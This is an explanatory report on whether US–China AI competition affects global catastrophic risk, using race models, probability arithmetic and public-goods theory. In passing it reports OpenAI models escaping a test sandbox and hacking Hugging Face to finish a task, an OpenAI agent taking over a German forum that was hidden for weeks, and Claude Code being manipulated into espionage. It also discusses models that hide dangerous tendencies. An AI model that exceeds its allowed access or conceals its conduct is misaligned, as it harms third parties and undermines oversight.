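# Whether US–China AI competition shapes global catastrophic risk from advanced AI

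## What the claim says and who builds advanced AI

The United States and China compete to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in these two countries make nearly all frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. This report examines whether the competition changes the global catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning the chance of harm on a worldwide scale, up to human extinction. Much of the policy argument is about the narrower question of how far care in one country can protect anyone if developers in the other are less careful.

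### Three separate claims

Arguments about the competition often run three claims together, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

One claim is that it matters which country builds frontier AI. President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on the technology "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The reasoning is that the leader gains economic and military power, and perhaps the chance to set rules for everyone else. That could be true even if every developer were equally careful.

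Another claim is that rivalry makes developers less careful. In a race, each side moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears the other will arrive first, and it may save time by testing less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", a pressure that makes every kind of AI accident or abuse more likely because it pushes developers to release systems before they have tested them properly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a similar pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Two companies in San Francisco can put this pressure on each other too, so haste at an American lab is not in itself evidence that China caused it.

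Another claim is that one country's safety work is wasted if the other country is careless. This claim does not depend on a race, because a disaster that began in one country could reach both even if each developed AI at its own pace. "Wasted" implies that the careful country gains nothing from its safety work. A milder version of the claim is that the country gains less than it hoped.

The distinctions matter because the claims support different policies. Someone who believes only that the winner's identity matters will want their side to win, while someone who believes only that rivalry leads to haste will want to reduce the rivalry. Anyone who believes both has a harder choice, since moving faster to win may mean giving up the care that would make winning worthwhile. The belief that domestic safety efforts are wasted can lead to opposite conclusions, either that an agreement with China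 is essential or that domestic regulation is pointless.

### Three routes to a worldwide catastrophe

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. The main feared cause is misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because developers train models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) that learned to collect a coin which always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

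According to the same source, such a system would be dangerous only if three conditions held together. It must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find the scenario implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

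In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing two models inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported that the models got out onto the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI said the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI tools, so the episode falls well short of the scenarios that worry Bengio and colleagues, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It does show AI models taking a harmful step, unasked, to complete an assigned task.

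Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, said it had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry and which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that bear on how easily it spreads and how well it evades immunity. The applicant may have been harmless, since Anthropic said that such research could lead to better vaccines, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). More worryingly, Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a skilled user do dangerous biology, but said it could not give the same assurance about its current models.

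The remaining route is war between great powers, which could happen without the AI malfunctioning or a criminal getting hold of it. One government might conclude that its rival was months away from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. If it expected to be at the rival's mercy afterwards, it might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres first. The rival could then retaliate with nuclear weapons, which both the United States and China have. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, this example is hypothetical.

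Unlike a war between countries, loss of control and misuse can begin inside one country and still injure people in all the others, because AI systems act through the internet and a model is a set of files that can run on suitable computers anywhere. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported that an American company's agent took over a site in Germany, which OpenAI called a "misalignment". In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed, with "high confidence", to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases with ties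 to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

An engineered disease would spread between countries even without the internet, because travellers would carry it. Many AI failures stay local, such as a faulty system that might disrupt one city's traffic. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover. Harm on that scale would almost certainly have spread beyond the country where it started.

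### Who builds frontier models

Companies, rather than government laboratories, build advanced AI in both countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest American models. China has a larger group of closely matched developers, with Moonshot AI ahead in late 2026. The table lists the main developers.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | No |
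| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Mostly not |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Not for Gemini |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Some older models |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Yes, for Llama |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Yes, for Ergo |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Yes, for its leading model |
| DeepSeek | China | V3, R1 | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Many models |
| Zhipu AI | China | GLM | Many models |
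| MiniMax | China | M2.5 | Yes |
| Ant Group | China | Ling, Ring | Yes |

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret, so customers send requests to a company's servers and get answers back without receiving a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* counts some of the world's most powerful systems as open-weight.

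Moonshot released its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two stages. On 23 October 2026 it began selling access through its own servers and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It published them on that date. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the model was about three months behind the best public American model by early December.

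Developers can block misuse more easily when a model is closed. Anthropic could block the chikungunya request because it passed through Anthropic's systems. Once someone has an open model's weights on a private machine, no company can block their requests, and the developer can't take the weights back. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for openness after the July break-in, saying that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI, ABC News reported.

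The split also does not follow nationality exactly. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is the strongest American open-weight model by the figures in Raschka (2026), *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Raschka also reports that Arcee AI, a little-known American start-up, began releasing the weights of its Trinity Large models in January. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States needed more open models to counter China's.

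The two industries are also less separate than the table suggests. American companies use Chinese models, and Chinese labs have been accused of using American models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's September report named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs accused of copying its models. The US government has made similar accusations. China has replied that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reported.

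### What chips have to do with it

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. To train a language model, developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Each calculation is simple, but training a frontier model takes so many that many thousands of chips must work together for weeks or months.

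Running a finished model also takes compute, and developers have found that a model answers hard problems better when it works through intermediate steps first. Bengio and colleagues describe this as one of the main sources of recent progress. A company with more chips can therefore train larger models, try more ideas, and run more copies of an agent at once. By February 2026, developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, the buildings that house the chips.

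The most advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Because the United States and its partners hold these positions, Washington can impose export controls, which restrict the sale or remote use abroad of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. One purpose of the controls is to preserve the American lead, meaning the length of time by which the best American models precede equally capable Chinese ones.

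Chips also interest people who want an agreement with China. Many proposals for verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) start from chips because large data centres are hard to hide. A large data centre fills several buildings and uses as much electricity as a town, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick.

The need for compute is a barrier to misuse mainly before a model is released. Running an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so a group that could never have built such a model may well be able to use one.

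### The idea of a race, 2017 to early 2025

- **July 2017.** China's government published a national AI development plan. It aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion.
- **October 2018.** *Wired* magazine ran an essay by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer that warned of an "AI Cold War" and urged the two countries to cooperate on technology.
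- **August 2022.** The United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with planned spending of about $280 billion, of which some $53 billion was for the semiconductor industry.
- **October 2022.** The US Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on selling advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It tightened them a year later.
- **16 November 2024.** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
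- **19 November 2024.** The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across all intellectual tasks. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.
- **December 2024.** DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored within two points of each other.
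- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers.
- **21 January 2025.** President Trump, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres by 2029.
- **27 January 2025.** Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent as investors reacted to R1.

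## Why care in one country may not protect the world

The claim that one country's safety work is wasted if another country is careless depends on four premises.

1. Harm crosses borders, so a catastrophe that begins in one country reaches the others.
2. More than one country can build dangerous systems.
3. Safety practice does not spread by itself.
4. The careful country cannot stop the careless one, or contain the damage it does.

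If all four are true, a country can take every precaution and still suffer a catastrophe that began somewhere else. Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind as the careless country, but a Chinese official could make it about American labs.

At least one leading developer has changed its safety policy for similar reasons. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the precautions Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry needs, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide ones by itself. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another motive for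 the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered very burdensome measures.

### A model with two numbers

Let *a* be the chance that American AI development causes a global catastrophe over some fixed period, such as the next 20 years, and let *b* be the same chance for Chinese development. The world gets through the period safely only if neither country causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that the two chances are independent, meaning that a failure in one country makes a failure in the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through is then (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*), and the chance *P* of a catastrophe is whatever remains:

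*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The percentages below are invented. Nobody knows the true values, and these only show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | *a* (US) | *b* (China) | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the riskier country | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| The same, after the US cuts its risk by nine tenths | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| The same, if China makes the nine-tenths cut instead | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
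| The US is the riskier country | 20% | 2% | 21.6% |
| The same, after the US cuts its risk by nine tenths | 2% | 2% | about 4% |

When China is the riskier country, a 90% cut in the risk from American developers lowers *P* only from 28% to 20.8%. When the United States is the riskier country, the same proportional cut lowers *P* from 21.6% to about 4%. The value of American care therefore depends heavily on where most of the risk arises. Two people could accept every premise and still disagree about policy because their guesses for *a* and *b* differ.

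Multiplying out the formula gives *P* = *a* + *b* − *ab*, so a cut in *a* lowers *P* by (1 − *b*) times that cut. With *b* at 20%, a 9-point cut in American risk lowers *P* by 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 points. The other 1.8 points don't lower *P* because American care makes no difference when Chinese development causes a catastrophe anyway.

The strong version of the claim, that safety at home does not help, is plainly false if *b* is 20%, because *P* still falls by four fifths of any cut in the American risk. The claim is nearly true only if *b* is near 100%. At 90%, the same 9-point cut would lower *P* only from 91% to 90.1%, but if *b* were that high, other problems would be more urgent than American safety rules.

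The strong version could also be true if American caution made Chinese developers less careful, perhaps because they saw a chance to take the lead. *b* would have to rise from 20% to about 27% to cancel the benefit in the first example. That increase isn't absurdly large, so dismissing the claim requires looking at how each country reacts to the other.

A weaker version of the claim, that *b* sets a floor on *P*, is true. Even if American developers eliminated their own risk, *P* would still be 20%. Each country therefore has a strong interest in how careful the other's developers are.

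The assumption of independence is doubtful. Developers in both countries train similar models by similar methods, so if those methods tend to produce misaligned systems, both countries could fail for the same reason. A race could also raise both *a* and *b*.

Suppose that advanced AI is either easy or hard to control, with an even chance of each. If it is easy, neither country causes a catastrophe. If it is hard, *a* is 20% and *b* is 40%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but *P* is now 26%, and cutting American risk by nine-tenths lowers it to 20.6%, a reduction of 5.4 points instead of 7.2. In the extreme case, Chinese development would cause a catastrophe in every situation where American development would, and American care would achieve nothing. Complete overlap is implausible, because different companies have different safeguards and make different mistakes. But partial overlap makes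 the strong claim somewhat less wrong than the simple formula suggests.

The formula also leaves out war between the two countries, which would come from their relationship and does not belong in either *a* or *b*.

### Transfer and protection

So far American care has had no effect on Chinese risk. Two more numbers can change that.

Transfer, *t*, is the share of one country's safety improvement that the other country's developers adopt. Suppose American developers cut their risk by 90%, from 10% to 1%, and Chinese developers adopt half of that improvement. Chinese risk then falls by 45%, from 20% to 11%, and *P* is 11.9%. If Chinese developers adopted none of it, *P* would be 20.8%.

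Protection, *q*, is the chance that the leader's success prevents a catastrophe the follower would otherwise cause. For example, a country with safe and very capable AI might use it to repair weaknesses in the world's software before a rogue system could exploit them. The formula becomes:

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*b*

With *a* at 1%, *b* at 20% and *q* at 50%, *P* is 10.9%. Adding this much protection to the half transfer would lower *P* to about 6.4%.

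In these examples, either transfer or protection lowers *P* more than the original American improvement did. If an American lab published a cheap and effective safety method, its adoption by labs in Hangzhou might do more good than its adoption in San Francisco.

A country may have to hurry to gain the lead that would let it protect others. Suppose the United States could either be careful, with *a* at 1% and *q* at zero, or move faster, which would raise *q* to 50% but also raise *a*. If Chinese risk is 20%, moving faster lowers *P* only if *a* stays below 12%. If Chinese risk is 5%, the limit is about 3.5%. The case for racing ahead to protect the world therefore requires believing that the other side is much more dangerous than one's own side would be in a hurry.

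These two numbers also help explain Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A pause would reduce the company's own contribution to the risk, but Anthropic argues that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. Others would then have less safety work to adopt, and so there would be less protection. Whether the world would end up less safe, as the company suggests, depends on how much difference its research makes to everyone else. Anthropic's own opinion isn't enough to settle this, partly because it earns money by not pausing.

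### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have for decades studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did not help to pay for them. They had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets from a weakest-link good, while the largest determines how much everyone gets from a best-shot good, to which smaller contributions add nothing.

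Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good was a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section and floods everyone. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates a best-shot good with a city that has several walls, of which only the highest matters.

If the leading country could defend others, protection from AI catastrophe would be a best-shot good. That country's safe and powerful AI would protect everyone, and a weaker system elsewhere would add little protection.

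Misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon will look for the least guarded model that is capable enough, and strict safeguards on other models won't stop them. The least guarded model is likely to be open-weight and could come from either country. The strong claim is therefore most plausible for misuse, at least once a sufficiently capable model is available without safeguards. Until then, the safeguards on the few closed models that are capable enough protect everyone.

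Loss of control is harder to classify because it only partly fits the weakest-link pattern. One uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but accidents can happen at any developer, whereas attackers can choose the least guarded model. If accidents happen independently, any developer that improves its safety lowers the overall risk, even if others remain more careless.

The two-number formula describes random failures of this kind. When *a* and *b* are small, *P* is close to *a* + *b* (in the first example, *P* is 28% and the sum is 30%), so loss of control is closer to the ordinary case, where contributions add up. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) allowed for mixtures of this case and the weakest-link case by giving smaller contributions more weight than larger ones. The more the two countries' failures overlap, the closer loss of control comes to the weakest-link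 case.

The type of good affects how careful each party is. In Varian's model of a weakest-link good, neither party has any reason to be more careful than the other, just as there is no point in building one section of a sea wall higher than the next. The party that gains least from safety, relative to what safety costs it, sets the level for both. But neither can rely on the other's efforts, because a party that builds a lower section floods itself too.

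In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks reproduces a textbook game that shows the incentives. Each of two players can pay 1 to contribute. If both pay, each receives 2. If only one pays, that player loses the money and neither receives anything. Paying makes sense only for a player who expects the other to pay, so each player mainly needs reassurance that the other will.

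With best-shot goods, by contrast, a country that expects another to provide the defence can save its own money, and if both do this there may be no defence. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with ordinary public goods, people undersupply best-shot goods more and weakest-link goods less. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments where players moved one after another.

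AI developers show some signs of the weakest-link pattern. Anthropic has made commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They were asking for a way to slow down together, which is easier to support than stopping alone.

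The sea wall is a poor model of the rivalry between the United States and China in one important respect, because the islanders are not competing. A country that saves time by neglecting safety might gain a military or commercial advantage over the other, so it could be tempted to neglect safety even if it trusted the other to be careful.

### How far harm spreads

Governments have already accepted much of the premise that harm crosses borders. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and others endorsed at a summit in Britain in November 2023, described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, warns that terrorists could use AI to threaten both countries and that a powerful misaligned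 system could do grievous harm to humanity.

But a country may be able to protect itself without waiting for others to be careful. Brooks points out that a resident of Hirshleifer's island can build a wall around their whole plot, including the side that faces the neighbour. If a square island is split down the middle between two owners, the cautious owner needs three side-lengths of wall instead of two, but stays dry even if the neighbour builds nothing.

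Countries can build equivalents of the inner wall against AI risks. They can repair weaknesses in the software that runs their hospitals and power stations, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile masks and vaccines. These measures help wherever an attack begins, but they cost more than dealing with the problem at its source. In Brooks's example, the two owners build five side-lengths of wall if they act separately, whereas a shared wall around the island needs only four. Some dangers might also get past any defences, such as a superintelligence that could outwit the people running them.

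Good defences make *b* smaller, but the premise still holds because a global catastrophe crosses borders by definition. American precautions keep nearly all their value against smaller harms, which is a good reason not to call domestic safety work wasted. If a faulty AI system blacked out Texas, the damage would mostly be in Texas, and American safety rules could prevent it whatever Chinese developers did.

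### Who can build a dangerous system

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, including several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count overstates how widespread the problem is, because most small programmes could never afford the compute for a frontier model. China's developers matter more, since Moonshot is only months behind the best public American models.

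A better objection is that American companies are ahead, so they will probably be the first to build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. If the danger is greatest when such a system first appears and nobody yet understands it, most of the early risk is American. The invented case with *a* at 20% and *b* at 2% would then be closer to reality, and a reduction in American risk would lower the world's risk by almost as much. This objection weakens once Chinese developers reach the same level, which could take months rather than years.

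Treating each country as a single developer also hides how its risk depends on the number of companies and how careful each one is. Six companies that each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe would together give their country a risk of 11.4%, and twelve would give it a risk of 21.5%. An American company could lower *a* without any diplomacy by persuading a careless American competitor to take more care.

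### Whether precautions spread

Developers can copy a published safety method with little effort. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international research project that would publish its safety findings for every country to use. Developers also have selfish reasons to adopt such findings. Customers do not want a programming agent that deletes their files, and no government, including China's, wants software it can't control.

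In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the development of Anthropic's current policy, argues that making AI safe enough to sell could take much less effort than making it robustly safe. This is a reason to doubt that self-interest will be enough. When a model misbehaves, its developers can train it not to, but the training might only teach it to hide its dangerous tendencies until people could no longer stop it. Such a model could satisfy its customers for years, so competition for customers would do little to spread the methods needed to expose it.

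The extra effort needed to make AI safe is also an obstacle, even if it is small. Karnofsky would still be worried if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many developers might try to build systems without the extra work.

The premise is therefore too strong, since some safety practices spread without any agreement. But *t* is likely to be higher for the everyday reliability that customers notice than for precautions against rare disasters. The lower value is the one to use in the two-number model, which is about catastrophe.

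### Whether anyone can stop a careless developer

Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Everyone wants to be ahead, anyone who moves too fast may step on a mine, and one explosion could endanger all the runners. He hopes cautious developers will together be strong enough to "contain" incautious ones, by stopping them from releasing dangerous systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

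Safe AI could help by finding and repairing security holes and watching for signs of dangerous projects. If safe systems were already in wide use, a misaligned one would also find it harder to make money or gain allies. Karnofsky is in effect hoping for a high *q*. His plan requires cautious developers to stay near the front, moving fast enough that other people's AI can't overpower them but slowly enough to avoid causing the disaster themselves.

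Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic. His 2022 post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) under human control could lose to ones that have escaped it, even if the controlled systems were more numerous and just as capable. One of his reasons is that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Another is that a controlled system must obey the law and respect other people's property, and its owners may not trust it to act without permission. An escaped system doesn't have to work within these limits.

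Byrnes's point about destruction is more convincing for some threats than for others. A single release of an engineered disease could infect people everywhere, whereas protecting them might mean vaccinating billions. Software is easier to defend, because one patch can protect every computer that installs it. But an American company can't simply install patches on the computers in Chinese hospitals and power stations, so a defence that covered China would probably need China's cooperation. The size and length of the American lead would also affect *q*, since a defender needs time to prepare.

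The alternative is to stop a dangerous project before it finishes. A government can do this at home by passing a law, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that it is much harder abroad, because no regulator has authority over both countries. An agreement would also need verification, and Sullivan points out that it is much harder to discover everything an algorithm can do than to count missiles and warheads. Karnofsky mentions that governments might threaten or use sanctions, cyberwarfare and even military attacks, though an attack could lead to nuclear war.

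American leaders draw different conclusions from their limited influence over China. President Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, ABC News reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay calling for slower AI development for safety reasons. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, but wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

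Karnofsky notes that people can easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer than everyone else's and that they should therefore go ahead. If both countries think this way, each will believe it is protecting the world from the other, which will give both a reason to speed up.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a real example of careless work hidden from other countries. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries later joined the 1972 treaty that banned them. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet military secretly continued its programme.

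In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated in the city and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

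The case fits most of the argument well. More than one country could do the dangerous work, the Soviet military did not follow American restraint, and outsiders could not stop the programme and took many years to establish what had happened. But the harm did not cross the border. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak stayed in and around one city. A leak of a contagious disease could have been far worse.

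An AI system that escaped control would be more like the contagious disease, since it might copy itself to computers in other countries. The comparison with Sverdlovsk also makes China look more secretive than it is. The Sverdlovsk laboratory was a closed military site, whereas China's leading AI developers are companies that sell their models to the public and often publish the weights, so foreign researchers can test the models. A closer parallel to the laboratory is a model that a company or an army uses internally and has not released. Outsiders would struggle to learn of an accident with such a model in China, and perhaps in the United States too. According to Collins, OpenAI hid for weeks that its agent had taken over a German forum.

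## Formal models of how a race reduces care

The two-number model treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but the risk from one country's developers may depend on what the other country's developers do. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They specify what each competitor can do and what it wants, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. This can establish that rivals would cut corners under certain conditions, but not whether the United States and China meet those conditions.

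### The precipice model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

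The value of *µ* determines how far recklessness can make up for lower capability. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, a reckless team will beat any fully careful one.

"Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of *e* above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

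Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But with *n* teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

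*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

up to the maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less care, as does a smaller *µ*.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its margin, Δ, over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth roughly *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise *s* to Δ/*e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile.

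Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sees that its margin is only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. Public knowledge would have lowered the risk if the weaker team's capability had been 0.4, because a margin of 1.1 lets the stronger team take every precaution.

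The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | *e* | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

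When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes a large risk only if every team is weak. If they also know each other's capabilities, a strong winner also takes a large risk when a rival is close behind, and for large *µ* a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer only if enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the fourth row.

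Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk is about 4% with five teams and about 5% with two, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

### Luck, and laggards who gamble

In the precipice model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Two other papers, early versions of which were hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, allow for luck.

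*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a parameter for decisiveness, meaning how strongly a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, about 65% when it is 6, and almost always when it is 50. The precipice model is the case where decisiveness is infinite. In most cases a more decisive race is more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

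The result about information can also reverse when luck matters more. As decisiveness falls, two states that know they are close have much less reason to cut corners, and states that know they are far apart barely compete. States that can't see each other keep taking risks because they don't know when they are safely ahead or hopelessly behind. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is above 6.

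They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4, so public knowledge of both arsenals would have shown that it did not need to catch up. In 1957, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme, which he had given low priority. These examples show how information can change the pace of a competition, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build missiles faster without testing them less.

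The United States and China fall between the cases of private and public knowledge, because each can study the other's released models but knows little about the models that the other's companies use only internally.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are as dangerous as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, safety falls to 55% of its previous level, provided that level was below the maximum.

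*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which two states gradually learn about a technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can deploy it without risk, unless the other state has already won.

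Whether a lead makes this race safer depends on how the laggard responds. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning even by cutting corners, it doesn't cut them, and the gap keeps the risk down. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a version of the technology it doesn't yet understand, which may push the leader to take more risk too. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble to have a chance of winning.

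The precipice model leaves out this gamble because a team with a lower score can never win by luck. In that model, a larger known lead never makes the leader less safe. In the two-number model, an American lead could lower *a* while raising *b*. A lead of a few months over a capable and hostile rival is closer to the conditions for gambling than a lead of several years would be.

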